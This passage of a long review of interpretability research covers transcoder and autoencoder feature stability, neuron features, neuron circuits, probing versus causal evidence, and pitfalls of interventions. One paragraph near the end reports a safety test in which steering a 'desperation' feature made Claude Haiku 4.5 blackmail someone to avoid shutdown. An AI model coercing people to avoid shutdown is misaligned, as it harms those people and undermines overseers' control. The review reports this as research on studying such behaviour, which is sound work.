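If a graph doesn't contain an expected step, the model may still take it. Suppose that graphs show a certain kind of step in 60% of the cases where the model takes it, and never show it otherwise. A researcher who thought the step as likely as not, and then failed to find it, should still give it a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 29\%$$

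The graph sometimes shows where to look next. If the path ends in error nodes, as with the scrambled malware request, the model may have performed a step there that the graph doesn't show. If an edge crosses from one token to another, the missing step may be in the attention pattern. If the model failed to do something, a contrasting prompt may reveal a feature that was inactive on the original prompt.

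Evidence that a model doesn't perform a computation is stronger when researchers find what it does instead. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found one set of attention heads that responds when the colour and the fruit match and another that responds when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the method one might expect, in which the model works out the fruit's colour and compares it with the one in the question. A separate step that works out the colour could still exist, but it doesn't seem necessary for answering the question.

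An experiment on the original model can also be done without a dictionary. Jacopin's test for planned rhymes swapped Gemma's whole internal state at the newline, including anything a transcoder would have left in an error node.

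## Do the same features return in a second training run, and do they match the model's own neurons?

If a feature corresponds to something in the model, a second dictionary trained on that model should contain it too. Researchers can check this without interpreting the feature. They train two dictionaries that differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting values, and count how many features of one have a counterpart in the other. They can also compare each feature with the MLP's neurons to look for a counterpart in the model itself.

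### Training the same dictionary twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and used the same eight billion training tokens in the same order. Because an SAE's features have no particular order, an algorithm matched the two sets one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

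A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two shared features can still differ noticeably. But chance alone would almost never produce such a match. The model's activations have 768 dimensions, and even the closest of 32,768 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2 with a given feature.

The two runs shared only 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs increased the number of matched features slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. The overlap between runs fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalise the size of the activations were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features on each token.

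Many features without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

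Identical starting values can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. Another group matched features between SAEs for adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in that collection had the same seed, and they think the matching probably depended on that.

### Features that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the seed test on transcoders and found that many of the features that returned were close copies of neurons. To compare a feature with a neuron, they first had to decide which direction a neuron reads. This is not obvious in recent models, whose gated MLPs give each neuron two input directions:

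$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x, \qquad u = W_{\text{up}}\,x$$

For large positive $g$, the function $\sigma$ barely changes its input, so the activation is close to

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

When $u$ and $g$ are both strongly positive, the first square dominates, and the neuron responds to the direction $W_{\text{up}} + W_{\text{gate}}$. When $u$ is strongly negative, the second square dominates, and the neuron responds to $W_{\text{up}} - W_{\text{gate}}$ with a negative activation. It writes along the same vector in both cases but with opposite signs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

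A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron in the model. In most of the 13 open transcoders examined, these features formed a distinct cluster. The table shows how common they were in seven of the 13. Its first two columns use a threshold of 0.6 at one layer, two thirds of the way through the model. The last two use 0.7 and average over many layers.

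| Model | Share of features, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, first half of layers | Share of activations, second half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
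| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 13.0% | 38.0% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The paper's headline result is that they account for over half of all activations in late layers. This depends on the layer and the threshold, and it holds for seven of the 13 transcoders under the stricter threshold with all the later layers included.

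Attribution graphs also contain many neuron features. For each of the nine transcoders tested, these made up roughly 40% or more of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers, but only 33% or less in the first third. So a researcher reading the late layers of a graph is often looking at what are effectively the model's own neurons.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, so neuron features aren't exact copies. A feature could have a clearer meaning than its neuron if it leaves out the weaker, more mixed activations. But if the neuron's strong activations are also mixed, the feature may be mixed too.

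### Which features return?

For the seed test, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on this layer, with 64 features active per token. They counted a feature as stable if a single feature in the second run matched both its encoder and its decoder with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Features in the dictionary | Stable | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
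| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The largest dictionary has about 30 times as many features as the smallest, but only slightly more than twice as many stable ones. It has 22,000 stable features, which is close to the 20,480 units in the MLP layer if each of its 10,240 neurons is counted once for each sign. In this dictionary, 91% of the neuron features are stable, compared with about 1% of the rest. The stable features account for only 14% of activations, so most of the features that fire on an ordinary token would be different after retraining.

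An appendix to the same paper reports a very different result for JumpReLU, the activation function used in Anthropic's CLTs and most of the open transcoders in the study. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features, about four in five, match no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave these features for future work. Their conclusion that stable features are mostly neuron features holds for most of their TopK transcoders, but not for this one.

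The two kinds of transcoder also differ in how far training moves the features' encoders from their random starting directions. In the TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features had typically turned about 90 degrees. Those of the other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many were above 0.8. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that ever fired had moved far, whether or not they matched a neuron.

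These leftovers from the start can hide agreement between runs. Suppose that training adds the same learned direction $r$ to two encoders with different random starts, $s_1$ and $s_2$. If all three are perpendicular and have length 1, the trained encoders are

$$e_1 = \alpha s_1 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;r, \qquad e_2 = \alpha s_2 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;r$$

and their cosine similarity is $1 - \alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.48$ this gives 0.77, which passes the test. With $\alpha = 0.6$ it gives 0.64, and the test finds no match, although both runs learned the same thing. Some unstable TopK features could be half-trained versions of one another.

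In an experiment described earlier, the researchers started each encoder at a neuron's direction, and 92% of encoders still resembled a neuron after training. The same inertia affects this result, because many of the encoders may have stayed where they began. In one such run, 69% of the features still did not qualify as neuron features, mostly because their decoders didn't match.

### How the MLP responds to small changes

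If a transcoder works like the MLP, the two should have similar Jacobians, the tables of how outputs respond to small changes in inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski measure this with Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the tables when each is read as one long list of numbers:

$$\text{alignment}(J, K) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}}$$

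A transcoder's table is a sum of simple tables, one for each active feature, so researchers can also calculate the alignment for a subset of the features. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. The neuron features alone matched that, while the other features alone reached about 0.05. Across six transcoders for Gemma 3 models, the pattern was similar in late layers. An equal number of the MLP's own strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

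This looks like strong evidence that the other features don't describe the MLP's computation. But the measure favours neurons if the MLP uses superposition, as a small example shows. Take four neurons that each copy one input to one output, and suppose they always fire together because they jointly represent one concept. A single feature can read the average of the four inputs and write it to all four outputs. Whenever the concept occurs, this feature rebuilds the output exactly. The tables are

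$$J_{\text{neurons}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their alignment is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, whereas four separate neuron features would score 1. With ten neurons, the single feature would score only 0.32. Olah had a similar reason to doubt that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly. A low alignment counts heavily against a feature only if one already believes that the MLP works neuron by neuron.

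### The neurons behind addition and line breaks

For two mechanisms, researchers have more direct evidence of what the neurons do. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced two-number addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. Groups of these neurons respond periodically to the numbers, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%.

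Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that write to the same small subspace as these neurons. In the larger of two open transcoders for the layer, they found 87. Of these, 63 had decoders close to one of the 28 neurons and responded to similar sums. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

The other 24 features are harder to interpret. Removing only the 63 reduced accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing the 24 as well as the 63 lowered it by another 45 percentage points. This last result suggests that the 24 may act as a backup, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training because of the first two results.

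The neurons have periods similar to those of the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark found in the same model. Periodic units can serve as the intermediate step in addition, so this similarity supports the view that Llama adds using trigonometry rather than a lookup table, though Claude 3.5 Haiku may add differently.

To study line breaks, the researchers wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at different line widths and recorded how each feature and neuron in Gemma 3 4B responded to the number of characters so far on the line. They chose the eight features at layer 20 with the clearest peaks. For seven of them, a single neuron peaked at the same position. So the model already had responses to these narrow ranges of character counts, and the transcoder did not create them by dividing up a smooth response.

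Neurons can't explain every feature of this kind. Across all 34 layers, 142 features passed a filter for peaked responses, and only 27 of them had an encoder close to a neuron's. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the filter too loose. They also found that the dictionary had split one neuron into two features, which both followed that neuron but peaked at slightly different character counts.

### Word pairs and the colour red

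Transcoder features detect specific phrases better than neurons do. In the test of Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 common word pairs described earlier, the chosen transcoder feature's strongest example contained the pair in 75.6% of cases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best neuron for each pair instead, the figure was 0.0%, although these neurons could separate texts with the pair from near misses quite well.

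This advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder passed the same check for 21.7% of pairs, while an ordinary TopK transcoder passed for only 2.6%. Neurons also did better in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs (the experts) and sends each token to a few of them. In Gemma 4 26B, the strongest examples for the experts' neurons contained the pair in 20.1% of cases. This may be because a mixture-of-experts model has far more neurons than a dense model, which could let each one specialise.

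A second example concerns the colour red. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them means "red" alone. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". The researchers could approximate the decoder of one such feature as a weighted sum of neuron outputs:

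$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

The cosine similarity between this sum and the decoder was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. Superposition predicts features like this one, which combine several mixed neurons into one clear concept. But Google DeepMind's open transcoder for the same model represented this prompt with neuron features.

The evidence is limited for early layers, CLTs and mixture-of-experts models. Neuron features are less common in early layers, where the clear word-pair features also occur, so the model may rely more on superposition there. The study covers only two CLTs, and its suggestion that cross-layer connections are unfaithful is preliminary. For mixture-of-experts models, the researchers trained transcoders on a single layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with 131,584 neurons. With ordinary starting values, only about a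 quarter of the neurons had a matching feature. The researchers advise against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for such models.

### Circuits made of neurons

If many features are neurons, one could build circuits from neurons without a dictionary. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. If the circuit is complete, the preference should remain, and it should disappear when they set only the top neurons to their average.

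With about 200 neurons, the results were almost perfect on both tests, and SAE features needed circuits of similar size. Earlier researchers had found neurons much worse than SAEs, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. The first was to treat the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons". That output is a sum of vectors from all the neurons, and its coordinates have no special role in the computation. Switching to the activations inside the MLP made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice was a noisy method of estimating each neuron's effect. The remaining gap closed when they replaced it with a method that, like an attribution graph, treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed.

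They then repeated the study of the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. Anthropic's researchers had found the same kind of step in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a CLT. Because two methods found it in different models, the "Texas" step is less likely to be a product of the dictionary. Neuron circuits also need no error nodes for the MLPs, because the neurons' outputs add up exactly to the MLP's output. But a complete neuron circuit can include many more units, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task.

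These results seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who compared transcoders with thresholded neurons in 2025. With the same number of active units, neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, and replacement models built from neurons made less accurate predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski at first got the same result for Gemma 3 4B. They then added one trained linear map, which adjusts the summed output of the strongest neurons at each layer. With this map, the neuron-based replacement model predicted more like the original model than the transcoder-based one did, although the neurons' reconstruction error stayed much higher.

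So which method does better depends on the metric. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that transcoders use part of their capacity to reconstruct details that don't affect the model's behaviour. But the comparison is uneven, because they trained the linear map partly on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had been trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. The fine-tuning experiment on GPT-2 showed that training on the model's final predictions improves transcoders' predictions too.

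Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on the sign and threshold used to select its activations. Suppose a neuron activates positively on apologies and negatively on dates. Anyone who collects its largest activations regardless of sign will call it polysemantic, although it is two clear units that share one output vector. The threshold matters because neurons matched transcoder features in sort evals only on their strongest activations. Keeping only the 50 or so strongest units on each token removes most of the weak, mixed activations.

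Whether neurons or transcoder features do better also depends on the task. Transcoders did better on word pairs, but on 113 classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, code and toxicity, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

### Are most neurons clear?

The strongest claim for neurons is Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Readers could count this as one concept with related offshoots or as three concepts.

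Cammarata also revisits the image model InceptionV1, which contains some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. Changing the architecture, but not the model's size or training data, raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%. This suggests that the network's design, rather than a shortage of neurons, caused the original polysemanticity. One neuron in the original model seemed to respond to both cars and cats, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that they share.

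Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the other parts of the model that caused or used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that was far more important than the others. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish texts that activate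 the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. As with labels for transcoder features, random texts make this an easy test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

inneratom-ai points out that the figure of 92.2% leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%. The growth in the number of neurons needed is also steep. In the Gemma 3 family, keeping the rise in loss to 2.9% took about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model and 286,000 in the largest. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which decides which tokens an expert sees. A neuron can look specialised because its expert receives only one kind of text. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a person can't read 286,000 of them for every token.

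Shone and Dunlap tested the outputs of neurons instead of their inputs. A neuron always writes the same vector, apart from its sign and size. If it stood for two unrelated concepts, it would add some of both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

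This fits their example of the neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and the author of a Gospel. It is polysemantic by the usual definition, since its inputs are unrelated, but it has one clear effect. If many neurons are like this, labels based on activating examples will make them look more mixed than they are, and the same would apply to the transcoder features that copy them. A follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

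### What an unstable feature may be

A feature that doesn't return in a second run could be an artefact, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe the same thing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar decoder vector. The average was about 75%. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but here the encoder did not have to match, and the dictionary was half the size. Most features returned in nearly every run or in almost none.

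The unstable features had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their firing less often, and this still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones did. The labels also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones.

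But taken together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. For example, three features that point 120 degrees apart in a plane can rebuild any point on it, with at most two active at a time. If we turn all three by 60 degrees, the new set works just as well. The closest directions in the two sets have a cosine of only 0.5, so the seed test finds no match, although both sets describe the same plane. In an artificial dataset with this kind of structure, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered the subspace but divided it differently in each run.

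For an SAE on the residual stream, neither set of three features is more correct, so a researcher should name the plane instead of the individual features. A transcoder is different because it is meant to describe how the MLP computes its output, and the MLP applies its nonlinear function to particular directions. Two transcoders that divide a plane differently may predict the MLP's output equally well, but they can't both be right about how the MLP computes it.

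Features can also be unstable because training fails to find units that are known to exist. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP to imitate one in Gemma 3 4B, with the same design and number of neurons (10,240). The copy had matches for 72.6% of the original neurons. A copy with half as many neurons matched 28.2%, and one with an eighth as many matched 0.9%. The smallest copy still explained about 85% of the variance in the output, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own units.

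Stability also doesn't prove that a feature is real. Two runs have different seeds but the same loss, so both can produce the same error. In the absorption example, a merged feature for "p and c" gives a lower loss than separate features whatever the starting values, so it should tend to return. A CLT's shortcut past an intermediate step should tend to return for the same reason. For transcoders, a match with a neuron is better evidence than stability, since the neuron existed before the dictionary.

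The seed test can still help researchers build better dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. During this training, some of its features became less reproducible, which suggests that a dictionary needs some features that vary from run to run.

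## When does a named feature show that the model uses a concept?

A feature can have an accurate label and appear in every training run without affecting the model's answers. When researchers say that a model "has" a concept such as Texas, they may mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the last.

| Claim | What it means for "Texas" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A feature tends to fire on text about Texas | Activations on texts with and without the concept, including near misses, and an allowance for the number of features in the search |
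| Decodability | Someone can tell from the activations whether Texas is involved | A classifier that works on new texts and does not rely on some other property that goes with Texas |
| Dependence | The model's answer changes when this information changes | Interventions on the original model, with controls |
| Distinct unit | The model computes with "Texas" as one separate part | Interventions that distinguish this feature from other ways of dividing up the same activations |

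### Reading a concept and using it

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division and illustrates it with refusal. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the refusal may be determined elsewhere in the model. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then refusal depends on them under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that there is no other refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work on unfamiliar attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues complain that papers often describe correlations as causes.

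A probe can even read something that the model has not computed. Suppose a model stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, so that its activation is $x = a\,u + b\,v$. A probe that reads the direction $u + v$ then gives

$$(u + v) \cdot x = a + b$$

A probe can read the sum of two numbers perfectly even when the model has only stored the numbers and may be about to multiply them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a probe for a word's part of speech may instead detect how common the word is, and that later layers may never use what a probe reads.

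Evidence that looks stronger can also fail. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their decisions draw on a cue in the prompt that had changed the decision. The researchers found a small set of components that accounted for most of an effect, activations that visibly changed the explanation when copied from another prompt, and a direction that predicted the cue almost perfectly. Each result failed the control designed for it. For example, the cue was easiest to read at layer 3, but only because the model had barely transformed the prompt's words by then. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly warns against assigning a meaning to an attention head just because the model needs it and its output carries readable information.

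### From Dallas to Austin

The prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas is one of the best cases for an intermediate concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku could reach "Austin" by working out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues fixed the feature labels and groups before testing them, then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

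As described earlier, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed stronger activations.

These results are good evidence that the model's answer depends on information about the state, which the model combines with the request for a capital. The swap is more informative than suppression because many disturbances could make "Austin" less likely, but few would produce "Sacramento". The "California" features might still promote "Sacramento" directly, without the model looking up a capital. One could check this by making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city, where the answer should become "Los Angeles".

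Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested the pattern on 100 such questions in Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. A language model grouped each graph's features by their descriptions and produced a group for the right state or country in 97 graphs. It had been given the question, which may have biased its grouping toward the right state or country, so the interventions are more convincing. Setting the group to zero made the correct answer less likely and doubling it made the answer more likely, including on questions that Gemma had originally got wrong.

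None of this shows that any one "Texas" feature is a distinct unit. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and writes the vector $d_i$, replacing one group with the other changes the activations by

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{California}} a_i d_i \;-\; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{Texas}} a_i d_i$$

The rest of the model receives only the sum of what the features write (one sum per layer in a CLT), so it responds the same way however the dictionary divides that sum. Two features that write (3, 0) and (0, 2) have the same effect as two that write (2, 1) and (1, 1), since both pairs add up to (3, 2). One dictionary might have features for Texan cities and Texan law, and another for Texas and the American South. We can't tell from the swap which is right. Arora and colleagues found a similar step among Llama's neurons, but that doesn't settle which units carry it either.

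### How interventions can flatter a label

Changing a group of features together can also make features with no effect look important. If only one feature in a group of ten affects the output, suppressing the whole group has the same effect as suppressing that one feature, but it seems to confirm all ten labels.

Reporting only the range of layers with the largest effect, as Anthropic's researchers usually do, is another way to get a positive result. Suppose that a meaningless change has a 5% chance of producing an impressive effect in any one range. If ten ranges were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

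$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Overlapping ranges are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Choosing the range on one set of prompts and testing it on another would avoid the problem.

Researchers also often push activations below zero, because setting them to zero has too little effect. Multiplying a feature's activation $a$ by $m$ changes the model's activations by $(m-1)\,a\,d$, so $m = -1$ has twice the effect of removing the feature. There is a reasonable argument for doing this. Suppose the "Texas" features carry 60% of the model's information about Texas, and the rest is in error nodes or features that the researchers overlooked. To cancel all of it, they need

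$$0.4 + 0.6\,m = 0, \qquad m = -\tfrac{2}{3}$$

But nobody knows the real percentage, and features never have negative activations in normal use. At $m = -1$, the total in this example would be −20%, which pushes the model away from Texas instead of just removing the information. The size of the effect is then weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on the feature. Jacopin's rhyme experiments are an extreme case, because they changed the output by "suppressing" features that were not active.

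Controls can catch some of these problems. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each steering direction with random directions of the same length, and also reverses it without changing its length. The random features in Hanna and Ameisen's planning experiments served as a similar control.

### Why a vague label can still predict an effect

Because the replacement model's predictions become less accurate over several layers, researchers often check only whether an effect goes in the expected direction. Suppose a group of features labelled "Texas" responds to anything about the American South. Suppressing the group should still make "Austin" less likely, as expected from the label. The labels "Dallas", "US states" and "places" would lead to the same prediction. If the model had given "Austin" a probability of 95%, most disturbances would lower that probability anyway, because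 it has little room to rise.

A more specific prediction distinguishes better between labels. Suppose suppressing the group has a 95% chance of making "Austin" less likely if the label "Texas" is right, and a 90% chance if the group is about the South. Seeing the drop multiplies the odds in favour of "Texas" by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If replacing the group with the "California" group has an 80% chance of producing "Sacramento" under the precise labels and a 5% chance under vague ones, seeing "Sacramento" multiplies the odds in favour of the precise labels by 16.

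Arithmetic allows even finer predictions. But when Patel and colleagues applied their automatic grouping to arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had found. Someone using those labels could probably still have predicted that suppressing a "numbers" group would make the answer worse.

### Two features for "green"

A May 2026 update from Anthropic shows that a good label can be misleading. When someone asks a model what colour grass is, several CLT features for "green" become active. Two of them fire on the same prompt token, have similar text examples and promote similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

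The researchers found the difference by using the TWERA measure described earlier to see which later features each one influences. The feature that changed the answer influences features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other influences features for hexadecimal colour codes, which are used in web design. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So the model can depend on a feature for one question about green but not for another.

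They then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and random ranking would average 0.5. The last column converts the scores into the right feature's average position in a group of four.

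| Information about each feature | Score | Average position out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Text examples | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Text examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.34 |
| Text examples and later features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |

Using the usual information for naming features was barely better than guessing here, though the groups were deliberately difficult and ten of them give only a rough estimate. Even with all the information, the right feature ranked second on average out of four.

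The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and only that one made the model blackmail someone when the researchers increased its activation. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not that the model would rely on it if it chose blackmail without steering.

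### Searching through millions of features

Most published features come from a search, which makes impressive examples easier to find. Patel and colleagues had a language model rate how interesting 1,000 graphs were, then examined the ten highest-rated themselves and found two worth presenting. In one, river features were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The search found a plausible case of planning, but it doesn't measure how often models plan.

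Large dictionaries also produce coincidences. With 235 of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT active on an average token, a passage of 100 tokens could activate up to 23,500 different features. If each passage activated that many at random, two unrelated passages would share about

$$\frac{23{,}500^2}{30{,}000{,}000} \approx 18$$

features. The real number is probably higher, since some features fire much more often than others. If both passages happen to mention Texas, any of these features could look like a Texas feature.

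Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method for limiting such false discoveries. It creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the property of interest. A classifier then predicts the property from the real features and the knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its knockoff, the feature's score is

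$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature with no connection to the property is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore shows roughly how many of the strongly positive scores are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, the method uses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

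Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Of these features, 129 passed the threshold of 0.158. The formula allows that threshold only if at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. On average, at most about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature for Texas should not predict whether a film review is positive, but it may still represent Texas well. A relevant feature can also fail the test if another feature carries the same information, as split features might. The guarantee depends on approximating the features' activations with a bell curve, although SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero. Seven of the ten highest-scoring features fired on more than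 half of the inputs, so they are unlikely to represent narrow concepts. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, the method tests for association, so passing the test does not show that the model uses a feature.

### Readable features from random networks

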